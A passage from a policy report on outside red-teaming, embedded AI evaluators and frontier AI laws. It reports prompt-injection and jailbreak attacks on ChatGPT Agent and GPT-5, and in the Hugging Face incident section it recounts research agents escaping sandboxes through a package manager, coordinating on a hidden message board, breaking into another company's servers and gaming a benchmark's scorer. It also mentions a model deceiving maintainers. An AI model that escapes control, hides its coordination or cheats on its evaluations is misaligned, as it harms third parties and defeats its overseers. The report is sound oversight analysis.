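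Outsiders have found serious flaws and companies have fixed them, which is the best reply to these criticisms. Davies describes finding attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's filters, and working with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix the flaws. NIST, CAISI's parent body, also says that CAISI's work with the UK institute led to concrete security improvements at both companies. The testers and the companies both have reason to speak well of this work, but OpenAI's account of its fixes is specific enough to be credible.

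Such accounts are rare, however. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

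The 86% figure means that outsiders usually can't tell whether testing changed anything. Companies may have fixed some of these flaws quietly, or before the evaluator published, and they have little reason to advertise who found their mistakes. Calling all red-teaming theatre is therefore too broad, but the charge fits announcements that list testers and hours without saying what the testers found or what the company did about it.

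### The repair of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and browse websites for its user, in July 2025. According to VentureBeat, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety had made 110 attempts to attack it before launch, and 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. The UK institute had also found seven universal exploits. Before the release, OpenAI fixed the problems these tests revealed.

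CAISI also had early access, which helped its team understand how the product worked before attacking the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

At first, CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five times would have had about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Specialists who looked only at the conventional software, or only at the model, might well have dismissed the problem.

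CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix or how often it worked then. The fast fix is good evidence that the report had an effect, but the only evidence that the fix was complete is OpenAI's own statement.

The UK institute's work on biological misuse included repeated retesting. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute models with fewer safeguards, details of its policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

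The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its rules, and to others by retraining its filters. In some cases, the institute had found settings that let harmful material pass in or out unchecked. OpenAI also tested its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found.

By the end, the institute could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This finding is more useful than a statement that OpenAI had fixed all known flaws, because it describes what an attacker would still have to overcome.

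*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes making this kind of follow-up routine. A company would document what it had changed and why, and an outside verifier would test the repair in the setting where people use the product. The verifier would also look for related faults that the repair had introduced or reopened. Each evaluation would end with a public statement of what it covered, its overall result and its limitations. For the two flaws CAISI found, such a statement would have needed only a few lines about the retest and could have omitted anything that would help an attacker.

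### Flaws that return and flaws that spread

A company can block a particular attack without fixing the weakness behind it. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported before launch, but Penligent notes that the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to continue the search after release.

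Prompt injection has been just as persistent. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, then found new attacks of this kind on its Atlas browser agent and issued another security update. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security* reports that prompt injection is likely to remain a long-term problem for AI agents. It is often harder to fix than a conventional software flaw because no single line of code makes a language model obey a hidden instruction. With a conventional flaw, a developer can correct the faulty code and check that the same exploit no longer works.

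Public evidence on whether repaired flaws return is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI checks new models against old jailbreaks, but companies don't routinely publish how many repaired flaws reappear in later releases. A table in each system card could show how many previously reported attacks the company retried on the finished product and how many worked.

Different products also share flaws. In the agent competition, attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. Participants found some attack templates that they could reuse just by inserting a new request. One produced forbidden behaviour in 58% of the test cases on Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

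Fixing a weakness in one model may not protect all of the developer's customers, because some will still be using an older model with the same weakness.

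## Who controls what evaluators see and publish

Commissioned testers usually give up some of their freedom to publish in exchange for access, so customers may never hear about the flaws these testers find.

### What OpenAI's contracts let testers publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, along with its promise that their pay never depends on results. Assessors may use their findings for research, teaching or academic papers, but not commercially. They must keep OpenAI's information confidential, and OpenAI must approve their publications in writing.

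The definition of confidential information covers unreleased models, anything those models write, anything a tester discovers by using them, and individual snapshots of a model. If a tester finds in July that a snapshot gives usable advice on making a toxin, and OpenAI releases a later version in August, her finding may remain confidential because the public never received the snapshot she tested.

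Under the looser terms in another excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, although trade secrets stay protected while they remain secret. Researchers can also publish non-commercial work on the version of a model that OpenAI has released publicly.

OpenAI reviews drafts for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. This can help evaluators, since outsiders may easily misread a company's internal records. The review seems to have been fairly light in at least one case. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5: details of OpenAI's assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

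The public sees only the reports that OpenAI approved. Because the contract terms are confidential, a tester who abandoned a report after a dispute might not be free to explain why.

### A report that companies could not veto

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received a lot of non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

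METR called this arrangement a meaningful improvement on agreements that required a company's approval, but listed the concessions it had made. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. Four companies took part openly, but readers can't tell whether any others dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

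METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced its choices. This need was one reason for the silent exit, and it led METR to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases, METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

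Dropping a weak claim is normal editing, but an evaluator might demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, and readers can't tell from the finished report whether METR did. METR stood by its conclusions and deserves credit for volunteering these details. They suggest that a company can influence a report without any contractual right to change it, because the evaluator wants the company to take part again.

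### The Hugging Face incident

Companies began promising much deeper access after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May 2026, when OpenAI was starting to train several research models that it didn't plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package manager that was connected to the internet.

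On May 12, an agent left a note in Artifactory, a package manager, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent tricked Artifactory into contacting the internet on its behalf. Agents used Artifactory as a message board to share methods for getting online. By July 4, they were generating so much activity that Artifactory went down. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

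One of those tests, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck rebuilt the message board and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They found publicly exposed Hugging Face login credentials and used them with previously unknown security flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the next day its staff linked the attack to the company's own agents.

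OpenAI attributed most of the attack to one internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. Some Sol agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reported that about 1,200 agents were involved between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats.

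OpenAI had limited the investigation to that week, although the first note on the message board dated from May. OpenAI described the earlier events in its own account, and the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted. But limits on scope can hide more than redactions do, because investigators can tell readers that a company removed a paragraph but can't tell them what they would have found in weeks they didn't examine.

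### Why companies promised to let evaluators in

In a September 2026 essay that SE Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. Both companies also signed the White House accord on working with outside evaluators.

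Apollo Research used the Hugging Face incident to argue that outsiders need to work inside companies. Until recently, evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo says testing at that stage would not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues more broadly that a model may do serious damage inside the company long before release, that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

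The incident fits the first two reasons well. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the main model as a product, because OpenAI never meant to release it, and monitoring failed to stop the agents in time. Testing released models was still useful. In June, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had already found enough cheating to make its measurements unreliable, which was a warning about how OpenAI's models behaved when they got stuck.

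Employee-like access might not have been enough either. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand how important the communication was. Embedded evaluators could have missed the significance too, though they would have been more likely to see it if their job was to look for this kind of behaviour and they could speak to both teams. Apollo also had a commercial, or at least institutional, interest in its conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

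### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October that METR's team had begun working at its offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

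OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part in the assessments, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's other assessors |
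|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Apollo: whether models undermine oversight. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run, and probably OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire: using models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Apollo: four months. METR and Goodfire: unclear |
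| Company approval of staff | Unclear | Required | Unclear |
| Employee interviews | METR interviewed researchers for its November assessment | Unclear | Apollo: pre-approved employees; OpenAI must know before it has substantive talks with others |
| Internal messages | Employee-like access to internal tools | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Pay | METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts tokens | None; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace | METR: as at Anthropic. Apollo and Goodfire: unclear |
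| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; for Apollo, not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Unreleased models | METR saw scores and records for its November assessment but did not test the models | Can test at least one, but can't publish the results | Apollo: selected models and checkpoints. METR: checkpoints from the training run |
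| Appeals | Unclear | OpenAI executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI has a procedure for disputes |

Transluce's staff will study how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and cheating after their main training. They can read a model's raw chain of thought, many transcripts from earlier tests, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

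Suppose Transluce discovers that one of OpenAI's tests misses a kind of lie that an unreleased model often tells. Its agreement prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models, so it couldn't publish this finding. It could look for the same behaviour in a released model and publish the result if it found the behaviour there. It could also describe the problem in the full report it must give to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can go directly to this committee if it can't resolve a dispute with OpenAI's executives.

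The committee might act on such a report, but the public wouldn't know what was in it. This gap is serious because an internal-only model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could have tested that model, found that it cheated and reached outside its sandbox, and been unable to publish the results.

Apollo faces a different restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would need to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it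 also makes an employee's account much less useful when OpenAI controls all the records that could support it.

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She argues that interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they have missed.

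OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The access can be deep and still limited, because seeing unreleased checkpoints is far more than most outside testers have been allowed, but an assessor who can examine only the records relevant to an agreed question is unlikely to discover a different problem.

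### METR's findings about Anthropic

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what an evaluator can achieve with deep access and limited freedom to publish. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its claim that the risks from AI-driven research were low. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of a model, and METR found problems with the sample size, the questions and their framing.

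METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first covered the danger that models would act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. In its October review, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples, omitted from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. It could warn readers that the public version was too reassuring, but could not show them those examples.

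In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but without METR, outsiders would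 not have known how close the estimate was to two.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the evaluator's own estimate. From August 12 to October 29, METR had studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October.

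Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

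Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their AI research. This argument is reasonable, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction.

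Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident for METR, gives several reasons to publish evidence as well as verdicts. AI companies can copy one another's safety practices only if somebody describes them in detail. Scientists outside the industry can contribute only if they know what is happening inside it. And if evaluators publish only an overall judgement, nobody can tell the rigorous ones from the friendly ones. The last reason applies directly to METR's November assessment. The first is weaker there, because much of the missing evidence was about how to do research faster, which competitors might also copy.

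For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR considered the best evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic makes only narrow redactions. However, the assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the terms for the embedded team, so it may have run under a different agreement. Anthropic kept its promise not to interfere with the conclusions. METR published several unwelcome ones, and it could tell readers when a finding depended on information they couldn't see.

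METR has also commented on Anthropic's redactions. Its March 2026 review of a report on Opus 4.6 assessed their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons for them (METR, 2026). In November, according to Brinsa, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. Among outsiders, only an evaluator who has read the redacted passages can judge whether they needed to be secret, so such comments are worth including in every report.

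### How independent are the evaluators?

Financial auditors have professional rules about whom they may work for. Embedded AI evaluators have little that is comparable, and several groups are trying to write some. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

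1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control what they write, and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
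4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding they can count on.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories include people who work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so some of them would benefit if companies accepted the letter. They also include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

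METR meets the basic tests of financial independence because it relies on donations, but its critics worry more about personal ties. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client firm would normally have to stay off that client's audit.

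METR says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. METR's repeated public criticism of Anthropic is the best evidence in its favour, while the best evidence against it is its admission that it took relationships into account in the Frontier Risk Report. METR could reduce the problem by not letting people assess companies where they have close friends or partners, although this would be difficult in a field where so many people know each other.

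Goodfire is harder to classify, but it is closer to a consultant than an auditor. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz considers the arrangement much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and the company plans to publish some of its findings.

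OpenAI has a better variety of evaluators than Anthropic, with four organisations studying different questions. Anthropic uses evaluators besides METR and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. But METR has the deepest access at Anthropic, is one of the four assessors at OpenAI, and has evaluated models from Google and Meta. If METR's methods miss a kind of problem, it could go unnoticed at several companies.

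METR can afford to hire more people, and doing so would partly answer Gyges's objection that it is too small to oversee Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times its 2024 spending. The money may have to last several years, and METR still has to find suitable people.

Neither company's redaction rules meet the letter's standard, because both cover far more than critical interests. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove much the same information. However, both companies let evaluators disclose whether redactions mattered to their conclusions, and OpenAI lets Transluce take complaints to its oversight committee, as the letter recommends.

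Neither company has to keep its evaluators. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic's main answer is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, so it shares that information with evaluators who can publish their conclusions. This explains why evaluators are useful, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can remove them. For now, METR's main protection is that ending its access after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic.

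Transluce is in a weaker position because its pilot lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access next time, or none. Transluce has chosen not to take payment, so it at least wouldn't lose income from OpenAI.

Company employees who help evaluators may also be taking risks. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried it was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

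The timing does not establish that OpenAI dismissed them because of their work with evaluators. OpenAI defended the new programme in its response to NPR, but that can't reassure an employee deciding whether to tell an assessor about a problem. The open letter asks companies to shield evaluators from retaliation and asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but it does not ask for equivalent protection for the staff who take part.

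The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes the AEF-1 standard, which the open letter cites as an example of how to write down conditions for credible evaluations. METR used the standard for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. The pilot's six weeks are longer than the standard's 20 business days, even with the Christmas holidays, so it probably meets that part. Following the standard's reporting rules doesn't guarantee an evaluator good access, but it lets readers see what was missing and compare evaluations.

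### What embedded evaluators can't replace

Embedded evaluators can examine things that customers don't see. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise from October 2026 in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Someone with a ChatGPT account couldn't have tried this, learned that OpenAI's agents had built a message board, or compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report.

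People with ordinary accounts can find problems that embedded evaluators may not look for. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. None sets out to test whether ChatGPT gives a 13-year-old dangerous dieting advice, or whether OpenAI's video generator shows women only as receptionists. OpenAI also chose which organisations to admit and agreed the scope with them, whereas newspapers and campaign groups choose their own questions.

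For the email assistant from the beginning of this report, an evaluator inside the company might find that training had rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, or that nobody read its monitoring alerts. An outside tester might find that one hidden sentence in a message makes the assistant forward a customer's tax return. The company could hear about both problems in the same week and need different teams to fix them, and fixing one wouldn't necessarily fix the other.

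Outside testers can also repeat one another's work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a newspaper publishes its prompts, others with accounts can try them on the same product and compare the results. To repeat METR's November assessment, another evaluator would need Anthropic's permission and the evidence that Anthropic removed.

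## Who must test, and who can act on the findings

A company can let testers in and still ignore what they find, unless a law, a contract or its own board makes it act. To compare the rules, it helps to ask whether anyone has to test, whether the company must disclose the result, whether anybody can demand a change, and what happens if the company refuses. In late 2026, the main regimes compared as follows:

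| Regime | Outside testing | Public disclosure | Who can demand a change | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Optional; the developer must do adversarial testing but can use its own staff | None for test results | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Signatories must arrange it, with two exceptions | A summary, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | European Commission, under the Act | Fines under the Act |
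| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Optional | Summary of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Optional | Much as in California | Attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in stages from January 2027 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Redacted audit report | Attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
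| US early-access framework, June 2026 | Voluntary access for the government | None | Commerce Department, which has used export controls | Anthropic had to withdraw two models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promised | No legal duty | Nobody outside the company | No legal penalty |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Promised "where appropriate" | No legal duty | Nobody outside the company | No legal penalty |

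### The EU's testing duty

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring red-teaming by law. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. But the developer's own staff can do this work. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate".

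The Code of Practice describes situations in which companies need an independent assessment, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified external evaluators test their models, in addition to testing by their own staff, with two exceptions. They can skip the external evaluation of a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier one. They can also go ahead without external evaluators if they looked for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

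These exceptions could cover many releases. Developers present a lot of new models as modest upgrades, but these can still be easier to attack, as Opus 4.8 was in several tests. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that a company could search in good faith and find none available.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

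The testing duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or disobeys an order can face a fine.

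These powers are much stronger than any American state's, but the public learns little from them because full reports go to the Commission's AI Office. An independent tester can't start the process directly. The Act gives businesses that build products on a model the right to complain, and a panel of scientific advisers can send the Commission a formal alert. If someone testing the email assistant found a dangerous flaw in the model beneath it, she would have to persuade the assistant's maker to complain or the panel to send an alert.

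### How disclosure laws can weaken promises

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess the risks and check the safeguards. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and report how much third parties were involved.

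Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the passage on third parties as a company's own policy commitment, which is different from a duty to commission an audit. A company without outside testers could probably comply by reporting that it had used none. That disclosure would still be useful, since several developers currently don't say whether they use outside testers.

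A company can face penalties for breaking its published framework, so a cautious company has a reason to promise less. OpenAI may be an example. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, compares two of the company's policies. The older Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress-testing safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, in which it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

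The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, and OpenAI still commissions a lot of outside testing. But under California's law, OpenAI faces penalties only for violating the weaker text. Legislators could avoid this problem by setting a minimum amount of outside testing instead of holding each company to whatever it chose to write.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, 2026. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the main addition to earlier laws, which generally rely on developers' own disclosures.

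The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published reports. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

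This is a compliance audit, and the auditor doesn't have to attack the system. The report must cover whether the developer substantially followed the Act, where it didn't, and how good its internal controls are. A company that followed its own procedures could therefore receive a clean report while a working jailbreak for its product circulated online. An auditor who tried the jailbreak would have better evidence of whether the controls worked.

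The Act bars an auditor if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. Microsoft presumably couldn't audit OpenAI under this rule. It's less clear whether the rule would bar an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of free tokens from the developer, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

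Members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition is narrow. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anybody is hurt doesn't count. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified under the fourth. Mythos 5's deception of an open-source project's maintainers during a government test probably wouldn't have, because the maintainers weren't its developer.

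From January 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a little like a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, and a bad test result would not prevent the company from filing it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. Illinois can charge it $3 million for a repeat violation, which is about 80 minutes of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and companies may well care more about a public finding that they misled people about safety than about the penalty. Still, a developer that expected a month's delay to lose it customers could easily decide to pay.

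### Bills in Congress and other states

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would take compulsory audits further. Proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin on July 23, it would set uniform national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

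CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill. OpenAI already pays for outside testing, so a legal duty would impose similar costs on competitors that don't. A single national standard would also be simpler for OpenAI than a different rule in each state. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

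The states have tried milder versions. Connecticut enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department can approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates will help companies defend themselves in court but won't protect them completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected companies from liability if they met a private body's standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. In all these plans, the state relies on private testers for work it lacks the staff to do.

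### Washington's early access to models

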